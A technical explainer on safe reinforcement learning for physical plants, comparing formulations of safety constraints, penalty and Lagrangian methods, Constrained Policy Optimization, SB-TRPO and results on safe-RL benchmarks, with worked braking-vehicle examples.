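# Safe reinforcement learning under hard constraints and validated safety envelopes

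## Reinforcement learning and what makes a safety constraint hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and favouring those that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the program may do while it learns or afterwards. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists typical limits on the torque on a robot's joints, the gap between a car and the next obstacle, the dose of a drug, the voltage on a power grid and the pressure in a chemical plant. An occasional breach is acceptable for some limits, but it may not be for a pressure limit, because a single breach can burst the vessel. When a limit must never be broken, one approach is to let the program optimise only within a validated safety envelope, which is a region of operation that engineers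 have checked beforehand.

### Learning by trial and error

The physical system under control is the *plant*. At each time step a *policy*, a rule that is often a neural network, reads the plant's *state* $s_t$ and outputs an *action* $a_t$. The plant then moves to a new state,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The function $f$ is the plant's dynamics, and an engineer's approximation to it is a *dynamics model*. The designer also supplies a *reward* $r(s,a)$, a number that scores each step. Learning looks for the policy with the largest expected sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$, in which the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The whole package of states, actions, dynamics and reward is a Markov decision process.

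The learner usually starts without knowing $f$, so it must eventually try an action to find out whether that action is better than what it currently does. Taking actions to gain information is called *exploration*.

A vehicle driving straight at a wall shows the difficulty. Its state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. The action is an acceleration, and the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at up to 5 m/s². The reward favours short trips, so a good policy drives fast and brakes late. The constraint is that the vehicle must never reach the wall while moving. Under full braking it needs $v^2/(2\times 5) = v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s.

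If the vehicle is 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, it has not yet crashed, but even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes failure itself from the states in which failure has become unavoidable. A rule that only forbids hitting the wall at the next step comes too late, so a workable constraint has to keep the vehicle out of those states too. A *safety envelope* is a set of states, with the actions allowed in each, within which the constraint can always be kept.

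Suppose the learner approaches at 20 m/s and tries braking at 60 m, then 50 m, then 45 m. Each trip is shorter than the last and earns more reward. These rewards don't show that braking at 39 m is different in kind from braking at 45 m, so a learner that uses only rewards finds the limit by crossing it. A learner that fits a dynamics model to the same trips can do better, because the vehicle stopped with 20 m, 10 m and 5 m to spare, which implies that it needs 40 m to stop. But this learner assumes that the brakes will work next time as they did before.

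Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, note that in many applications the constraints apply from the first step, so there is no practice period in which violations are acceptable. A drone, for example, cannot explore by accelerating into a building. The paper's algorithms need some initial information about the dynamics. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, make the more general point that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Data can refine this prior knowledge, but the controller must take its first action on the plant before it has any data from the plant.

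Training in a simulator or on records of past operation avoids crashes during learning because the learner never controls the real plant. The policy could still cause a crash when it is first used there.

### Five kinds of constraint

Researchers formulate safety requirements in several ways, which differ in how strong a guarantee they give. All of them start from a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ that measures harm at each step, for instance 1 when a vehicle hits a wall and 0 otherwise. The total over an episode is $C=\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$, often with $\gamma=1$ so that late harm counts in full. Here $b$ denotes the permitted amount of cost and $\varepsilon$ a small probability.

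| Constraint | Formula | Meaning for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le b$ | Average cost per trip is at most $b$ |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(C>b)\le\varepsilon$ | At most a share $\varepsilon$ of trips exceed $b$ |
| Tail-risk limit | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)\le b$ | The worst share $\varepsilon$ of trips cost at most $b$ on average |
| Almost-sure constraint | $\Pr(C\le b)=1$ | Every trip stays within $b$, barring events of probability zero |
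| Constraint at every step | $\Pr(c(s_t,a_t)\le b_t)=1$ for all $t$ | No single moment exceeds its limit |

In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), an agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost within a limit. The CMDP is the standard formulation in safe reinforcement learning, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same algorithms can estimate both.

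A chance constraint can bound either the probability of a violation at each step or the probability of any violation in the whole run. If steps are independent, a policy that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step completes a 1,000-step run without a violation only about 37% of the time.

The tail-risk limit uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes. Its formal definition is

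$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^{+}\big]\right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gives the reason for wanting it: a chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds $b$ and ignores by how much. (Some papers write the subscript the other way round, so that 0.9 means the worst tenth.)

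A *hard constraint*, in the sense that matters for validated envelopes, is the every-step kind with its assumptions spelled out:

$$s_t\in S_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and for every disturbance } w_t\in W.$$

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) states the first half in this form, as a condition that must hold at every time step while the agent maximises reward. The set $W$ contains the disturbances that the engineer commits to making the system withstand, and defining it requires a boundary but no probabilities. Limits on averages, which single runs may exceed, are called *soft constraints*.

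Papers use the word "hard" for different kinds of constraint. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call a chance constraint "hard" because the optimiser must satisfy it before pursuing reward. Kushwaha and colleagues also call CMDP cost limits hard constraints, but Brunke and colleagues place a limit on expected cost in the lowest of three safety levels, where the system only "encourages" compliance. Because the meaning varies, it helps to check the formula behind a claim of hard safety.

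A single system can have both soft and hard constraints. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) treats the aircraft's operating limits as soft constraints, and limits such as the load on the airframe during a manoeuvre as hard ones. Breaking a hard constraint counts as physical failure and ends the episode.

### Which constraints imply which

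A crash ends the trip, so $C$ is either 0 or 1. If a policy crashes the vehicle in 1% of its trips, the expected value of $C$ is 0.01, and the policy exactly meets a limit of 0.01 expected crashes per episode. Over 1,000 trips, it still produces about 10 crashes, and the chance of having none is roughly 1 in 23,000. Tightening the limit to 0.001 cuts the expected number of crashes to one, but any positive limit still allows some crashes.

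The other formulas give different results for the same policy. It meets a chance constraint that allows crashes on 1% of trips. The worst tenth of its trips contains all the crashes, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 0.1 crashes per trip, which is ten times a tail limit of 0.01. It also violates any constraint that requires trips to be crash-free with probability 1.

For a given budget $b$, the implications run in one direction. If every episode stays within $b$, so does the average of the worst share of episodes, and the tail-risk limit holds. The tail-risk limit implies the expected-cost limit, because the average cost of the worst episodes is never below the average cost of all episodes. It also implies the chance constraint with the same $b$ and $\varepsilon$, as Tangri and Calliess set out, but the reverse does not hold. The expected-cost limit alone constrains single episodes only through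 Markov's inequality, by which at most one episode in $k$ can cost $k$ times the budget or more. A chance constraint does not limit the average cost, because the few episodes that exceed $b$ can have arbitrarily high costs.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out the relations among seven constraint formulations that researchers use. They count one kind of constraint as convertible into another if the second can allow exactly the same policies.

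- An almost-sure limit on a total can be turned into a constraint at every step. The trick is to carry the unspent budget along as a running number. If the vehicle may spend 3 seconds per trip above the speed limit, a counter starts at 3 and runs down, and the step-by-step rule is never to speed once it reads zero.
- An expected-cost limit can be turned into a limit on the expected cost at each step in the same way. The converted limit is still an average, so the conversion makes nothing safer.
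- A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a cautious stand-in for a chance constraint on the whole run. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step is unsafe never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps.

The expected number of unsafe steps is a more cautious stand-in for the probability of a violation when violations last longer. If 1% of runs violate the constraint and each of those spends 50 steps in the unsafe region, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the probability of a violation. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) removes this gap by counting only the first violation in each run. The expected count then equals the probability of ever violating the constraint, so a problem with a chance constraint on the whole trajectory becomes an ordinary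 CMDP. The vehicle's crashes already have this property because each trip has at most one crash.

The soft constraint in a CMDP becomes hard when its budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero means that the cost is zero in every run, up to events of probability zero. Massiani and colleagues show that this zero-risk problem reduces to unconstrained learning inside the set of states from which failure is avoidable, and that it has an optimal policy that is deterministic. With any positive budget, the optimal policy may have to choose actions at random, taking the risky one just often enough to use up the budget.

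In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the gap between average and tail cost for policies trained with five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. This range slightly overstates the case against averages, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average, so they failed even the average constraint. The ninth is stronger evidence because its mean cost of 19 was within the budget, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

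Wachi and colleagues observe that policies under almost-sure constraints, which are stronger than constraints on an average, usually earn less reward, and they say the choice of constraint should depend on the application. For a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into chairs, a constraint that holds on average is enough.

### Noise without limits

The definition of a hard constraint includes a set $W$ of disturbances, and it is natural to ask what happens without one. Schiffer and Janson study about the simplest plant there is, a position that follows

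$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control input, $a$ and $b$ are here fixed numbers that describe the plant, and the position has to stay within an interval. If $w_t$ follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), then whatever the controller does, there is some probability that the next position lies outside. Knowing $a$ and $b$ perfectly does not help. No policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1, and no amount of learning will find one.

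One option is to require safety only with high probability. Schiffer and Janson allow a small probability $\delta$ of leaving the interval at any time in $T$ steps, and divide it equally among the steps. Each step's share shrinks as $T$ grows, so the controller must keep a larger margin from the edge. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) likewise bounds the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps, instead of requiring the system to stay inside forever.

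Cordiano and colleagues show that a plant can meet a chance constraint over an infinite horizon, even under unbounded noise, provided the noise fades as the plant settles. Suppose the controller at least halves the expected squared distance from a target at every step, the plant starts 1 m from the target, and the limit is at 20 m. Summing their bound over all future steps gives a violation probability of at most 0.5%. This is still a chance constraint, and the result does not cover disturbances that persist, such as a steady wind.

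The alternative is to assume that the noise is bounded, as most work on safe control does. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that known bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers overly conservative. The objection is reasonable, but stating a bound at least lets an engineer examine the risk. Suppose the vehicle's position picks up a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m at every step, ten steps a second, and the engineer assumes that no error exceeds 0.5 m. A Gaussian exceeds five standard deviations about six times in ten million. An hour has 36,000 steps, so about 2% of hours contain at least one error outside the bound. The guarantee does not hold in those hours, though the vehicle may well be nowhere near the wall. The constraint is hard as long as the noise stays within the assumed set $W$, so the remaining risk comes from noise outside $W$.

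### A large penalty is not a constraint

A common shortcut is to leave constraints out and subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the plant fails. For a plant with random disturbances, this is generally not equivalent to a constraint, because the optimal policy will still risk failure when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, and braking late saves time worth 5 points but leads to a crash once in 1,000 trips. The expected penalty is 1 point and the expected gain is 5, so the optimal policy brakes late and sometimes crashes. A penalty of 10,000 would stop the late braking, but other risks could still be worth taking.

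Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty can reproduce a hard constraint exactly, so that every optimal policy is safe and is the best of the safe policies. Larger penalties also work, so the designer doesn't need to find a precise value. The proof assumes that the plant has no random disturbances, that the learner finds the exact optimum, and that states from which failure is unavoidable lead to failure within some maximum number of steps $T_f$.

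The required penalty grows in proportion to $\gamma^{-T_f}$, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives later. A vehicle at 20 m/s that has just missed its last chance to brake takes almost 4 seconds to reach the wall, or 40 steps of 0.1 s. Over those steps, discounting multiplies the required penalty by 1.5 with $\gamma=0.99$ and by 68 with $\gamma=0.9$. In a toy model of a satellite, a reward of 1 per step for staying near the right orbit required a penalty of 111.

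The result is not guaranteed outside these conditions. If the designer permits a small positive risk, a penalty cannot reliably specify that level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best permitted policy takes a dangerous action one time in ten. Only one penalty value makes that policy optimal, and at that value policies that take the action at any other frequency, even every time, score equally well. They leave open whether any finite penalty ensures safety when a neural network approximates the optimum, the method almost everyone uses. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the analysis to policies deliberately kept somewhat random, for which a large penalty yields only approximate safety.

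Penalties can still be useful. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and did better than algorithms built for constrained problems. But their theorem concerns the policy at the end of learning. Until then, the agent learns to avoid crashes by crashing and being penalized.

### Four arrangements

Systems that combine learning with safety limits differ in what may change while the plant is running. Brunke and colleagues note that data can update either the policy or the component that guards it, which gives four arrangements: neither is updated, only the policy is, only the guard is, or both are.

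In the loosest form of safe reinforcement learning, the policy learns under soft constraints only. For example, a vehicle may have a limit of 0.01 crashes per trip, and the algorithm pushes the average towards it. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for limits on cumulative cost usually aim to reach the required safety after learning has converged and merely encourage it before then. This is a problem on a real plant, where the early episodes are the dangerous ones, though it hardly matters in a simulator.

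A *frozen policy* is one whose parameters do not change in service. Engineers train it, stop the learning, and verify the result before deploying it. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) follows this order, training the policy under a CVaR limit and then checking which states it can reach. For the vehicle, the check would establish that the policy brakes in time from every combination of speed and distance in the approved range. The soft constraint during training only has to produce a good candidate, since the safety claim depends on the verification. A frozen policy cannot, however, adjust when the tyres wear.

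*Learning in service* means changing the policy's parameters while it controls the real plant. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would take the plant outside a fixed envelope. At 20 m/s, for example, the learner may try braking at 45 m, 43 m or 41 m, but at 40 m the filter applies the brakes. The safety argument therefore does not depend on what, if anything, the policy has learnt. The hypersonic flight study applies this structure to a mathematical model of the aircraft. It first removes every state from which no safe action exists, and the learner chooses only among the actions that remain.

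That argument assumes the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a filter that intervenes at 40 m allows a crash. With better brakes, at 8 m/s², it needs only 25 m, so the filter intervenes 15 m too early. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that fixed constraints can become unsafe or too cautious as conditions change, and proposes generating constraints from a forecast of those conditions.

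Some systems revise the safety envelope itself from data. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) estimates the size of disturbances from measurements and uses the estimate to compute the safe region. The estimated bound holds with a chosen probability at any single state, which is a weaker guarantee than holding at all states at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also relies on a model learnt from data, and guarantees safety only with high probability. If the envelope is fixed, bad data can affect only the policy, and the filter still blocks unsafe actions. But if data can change the envelope, a month of dry roads may shift the braking point from 40 m to 35 m, and the filter will still enforce 35 m when the roads are next wet.

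## Optimising a policy under average-cost limits

Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning try to solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which a policy $\pi$ has an expected reward $J_R(\pi)$ and an expected cost per episode $J_C(\pi)$ that must stay within a budget $b$. If the plant has a modest number of states and known dynamics, a linear program finds the exact solution, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. A neural network that controls a plant with unknown dynamics has to approach the solution through many small updates, and its cost can exceed the budget during training.

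### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, so the difficulty lies in choosing $\lambda$. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot at several fixed values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ the robot incurred very high costs, and with $\lambda=5$ it never learned to earn any reward.

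The Lagrangian method therefore adjusts the price during training by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost $J_C$.
2. Set $\lambda$ to $\max(0,\ \lambda+K_I(J_C-b))$, where $K_I$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.
3. Improve the policy by a small change to its parameters that increases $J_R-\lambda J_C$.

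Suppose the vehicle from the previous section may exceed the speed limit for an average of 3 seconds per trip. A policy that speeds for $x$ seconds earns $10x-x^2/2$ points, so speeding adds points at a rate of $10-x$ per second. Without the 3-second limit, the best policy speeds for 10 seconds. At 3 seconds the rate is 7, so the correct penalty is $\lambda=7$ points per second. Each policy update moves $x$ by half the difference between the rate and the penalty, $x\leftarrow x+\tfrac12(10-x-\lambda)$. The table shows four updates of this method, starting from $x=10$ and $\lambda=0$ with $K_I=1$, alongside a variant explained below.

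| Update | Speeding, standard method (s) | New $\lambda$ | Speeding, with proportional term (s) | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 10.50 | 4.75 | 9.63 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 10.50 | 2.56 | 8.09 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 2.23 | 7.16 |

In the standard method, $\lambda$ reaches the correct value at once, but the policy has only partly adjusted, so the remaining excess at the second update raises $\lambda$ to 10.5. At the third update the vehicle is exactly at the limit, so $\lambda$ stays at 10.5, which is 3.5 too high, and speeding time keeps falling, to 1.25 seconds. While the vehicle is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls, eventually to 6.1, and at the eighth update the vehicle is over the limit again, at 3.44 seconds.

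The cause is that $\lambda$ is a running sum of past excesses. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers call this rule integral control, and that a badly tuned integral controller typically lags the quantity it controls by a quarter of a cycle. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the simulated tasks they tried. Jumping straight to the best $\lambda$ for the current policy would not help, because the objective is linear in $\lambda$. The best value is therefore zero when the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value when it is over, a pattern that Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call "bang-bang" in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

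Stooke and colleagues borrow the usual remedy from control engineering, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta=J_C-b$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term $K_P\Delta$ responds to the current excess before the sum builds up, and it disappears when cost returns to the limit. The right-hand columns of the table use $K_P=0.5$ and $K_D=0$. Speeding there never drops below 2.2 seconds, and its later peak is 3.04 seconds instead of 3.44. The derivative term raises the penalty when cost is climbing, even if the policy is still within the limit.

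In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, a large enough integral gain $K_I$ removed the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier then swung between extremes and the policy earned less reward. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping rewards high. It also reduced the total excess cost during training on all four tasks where they compared training with and without the term over a wide range of $K_I$.

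Others have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and standard versions on its tasks, even after substantial tuning. *LOCU* (2026) found that, on a task with several constraints, PID multipliers kept costs near their limits only in a narrow range of settings. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add parameters to tune. Oscillation remains an active research topic. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of unknown disturbances to the controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation gets worse when a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to every state.

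Intermediate policies may be unsafe even when the multiplier $\lambda$ is well damped. Stooke and colleagues observe that the convergence proofs require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy, so the policy may violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy along the way close to the budget. It has no price that carries over from one update to the next. Each update instead solves a small optimisation problem of its own. If $\theta_k$ are the policy's current parameters, and $g_R$ and $g_C$ are the gradients of reward and cost (the directions in which they rise fastest), the new parameters solve

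$$\max_\theta\; g_R^\top(\theta-\theta_k)$$

subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k)-b+g_C^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

The condition with $\delta$ defines the *trust region*. It limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old policy's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The matrix $H$ describes how that divergence grows as the parameters change. The limit is necessary because the gradients come from episodes run under the old policy and become unreliable as the new policy moves further from it.

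The other condition is the cost constraint with a straight line in place of the true cost curve. If the vehicle currently speeds for 2.8 seconds against a budget of 3, the update may add at most 0.2 seconds according to the linear prediction. At 3.3 seconds, the update has to remove 0.3. Sometimes no policy in the trust region can remove enough. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers predicted cost fastest:

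$$\theta=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_C^\top H^{-1}g_C}}\;H^{-1}g_C.$$

After either kind of step, a line search shortens the move until estimates from the sampled episodes satisfy the conditions.

The true cost curve is not straight, so an update can still breach the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the breach for updates that solve the constrained problem:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

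The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action instead of the old policy. With the common settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the fraction is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. A state in which one wrong action leads to a collision can easily push $\epsilon_C$ above that. Tangri and Calliess, whose method inherits this dependence on $\gamma$, add that such bounds omit the error from estimating costs on a finite sample of episodes. The guarantee therefore explains why small steps help, but it is too loose to certify an update on a real plant.

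CPO did much better than the bound suggests, at least in its original tests. A point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. In a second task, the first two had to collect apples among bombs. CPO drove the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian baseline with the same trust region usually satisfied the constraint in the end but often over- or under-corrected. Its cost for the four-legged robot spiked around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and $\lambda$ was too low for the new behaviour.

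In most of these tests, CPO constrained a stricter, smoother cost that also included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This provided a signal before any violation occurred. Many later benchmarks do not provide such a signal.

### Benchmark results

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and it became the common test for these methods. In each 1,000-step episode, a robot moves towards goals among randomly placed hazards, and touching a hazard adds to the cost. The robots range from a point to a twelve-jointed quadruped. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in the comparison published with the suite. Lagrangian methods also ranked highest for safety on *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, where CPO-type methods kept rewards high but became less safe on robots with many joints and sensors. The result in CPO's original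 paper has therefore not held up as a general ranking.

Safety-Gymnasium succeeded Safety Gym in 2023 and is now the most widely used benchmark suite. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The paper's own method adds a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the budget, because a multiplier that starts at zero has no effect until the policy exceeds the budget. Only this method and one other kept the mean cost below the budget on all four robots. On one robot, a Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 515 against a budget of 450, with a 95% confidence interval of ±294. The budgets were generous, since Yang and colleagues set them at half the cost of a learner that ignores the speed limit.

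The broadest recent comparison is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark that runs much faster because it uses graphics processors. They trained seven safe-learning methods, plus an unconstrained one, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method had ten runs per task, each with a different random seed and 500 million steps. They called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. All but the last two columns of the table give the share of the eight tasks on which the final policy was safe.

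| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest reward while safe (of 24) | Treatment of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 | Ignores it |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 | Subtracts it from the reward |
| PPOLag | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 | Lagrange multiplier |
| PPOPID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 | Multiplier with PID updates |
| PPOSauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 | Adds the unspent budget to the state |
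| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 | Penalty that grows after violations |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 | Trust region, similar to CPO |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 | Alternates reward steps and cost steps |

The plain Lagrangian method kept the most tasks within budget but seldom earned the most reward. P3O earned the most reward on a third of the 24 combinations but exceeded the budget on more than a quarter of them. PID updates were less safe than the plain Lagrangian method. This doesn't directly contradict Stooke and colleagues, because their improvement was in costs during training and these figures describe the final policy.

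A robot that touches a hazard in every episode still counts as safe in this table if its average cost stays below 25.

Tomilin and colleagues also give reasons to doubt small differences between methods. The 95% confidence interval of a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds and still ±22% with five. On one task, lowering a general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, above the previous best method. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that results depend crucially on $\lambda$ and that there is little empirical evidence about updating it automatically.

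A method with a lower average cost can still have costlier worst episodes. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* recorded a mean cost of 13.7 for the PID multiplier and 16.7 for a standard one, but the costliest 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID updates and at least 64 without them. The paper's own method, listed as "PPOSauté" and run in a different implementation, had a mean cost of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, however, the same idea mostly behaved like a learner with no constraint, so a strong result on one set of tasks is weak evidence about another.

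### Setting the budget to zero

A CMDP with a budget of zero amounts to a hard constraint, but the algorithms above work badly with $b=0$, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explain in *SB-TRPO*. A standard multiplier rises with every violation and can never fall, because the cost is never below budget. The result then depends heavily on the initial value of $\lambda$, since a low value allows violations and a high one makes the policy too conservative to do its task.

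A different problem with CPO is that, until its policy is perfectly safe, it spends much of its time on recovery steps that ignore reward. For example, a robot might choose between staying in a corridor and entering a room where one action is dangerous and another is safe and earns reward. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action, but while the robot still sometimes picks the dangerous one, entering more often raises the expected cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a two-state problem of this kind CPO never raises the probability of entering, so it can end up with a safe policy that earns almost no reward.

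Their algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for less cost reduction at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost that any policy in the current trust region can achieve. The update solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),$$

again within the trust region. The *safety bias* $\beta$ is the fraction of the achievable cost reduction that the update must deliver. At $\beta=1$ the method reproduces CPO, including its recovery steps. The main experiments use $\beta=0.75$, which leaves some room in every update to improve reward.

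In practice the algorithm computes a step $\Delta_R$ that is best for reward and a step $\Delta_C$ that is best for cost, and mixes them:

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_R+\mu\,\Delta_C.$$

The update uses the smallest $\mu$ that achieves the required cost reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower the predicted cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. With $\beta=0.75$, the update must lower the predicted cost by 1.5, which gives $\mu=2.5/3\approx0.83$. If the reward step alone lowered it by 1.5 or more, $\mu$ would be zero. A line search then checks the step against the sampled data.

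For problems with finitely many states, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost and, if $\beta<1$, to the best reward among lowest-cost policies. The theorem doesn't cover the practical version. For that version, they show only that, with exact gradients, a sufficiently small step lowers cost, and that it doesn't lower reward unless the cost step points against the reward gradient.

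The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms, whose cost budgets were set to zero, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Tasks with hazards or boundaries were run at the hardest level. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. The figures below are averages over the last 50 episodes of training.

| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without a violation | SB-TRPO: mean cost | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: episodes without a violation | CPO: reward |
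|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 8.0 | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
| Car Push | 71% | 14 | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 18 | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 18 | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% (rounded) | 0.0003 | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 0.87 | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |

As intended, SB-TRPO earned positive reward on every task, while CPO earned negative reward on five of the seven, and recordings show CPO's car avoiding the area where the task takes place. But CPO was clearly safer on three of the four Push and Goal tasks. A higher $\beta$ makes SB-TRPO safer but lowers its reward, so the method improves the trade-off between safety and reward without removing it.

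On the hardest task, about one episode in three contained a violation. These violations were substantial, since a mean cost of 18 over all episodes works out at about 53 per episode with a violation. None of the eleven algorithms completed more than 93% of episodes without a violation on any of the Push and Goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy gradients and sparse cost signals. A near miss adds no cost, so the policy gets little information about hazards until it hits one.

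Relaxing the budget did not generally help. With a budget of 15, CPO's share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 54% on Car Circle and from 99% to almost zero on Swimmer Velocity, where reward did not improve meaningfully.

### Where average limits are the right tool

Lagrangian methods don't guarantee that any particular policy reached during training meets the cost limit, and CPO's bound is usually too loose to rely on. Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration out of scope and assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Training on a real plant needs another mechanism to prevent violations.

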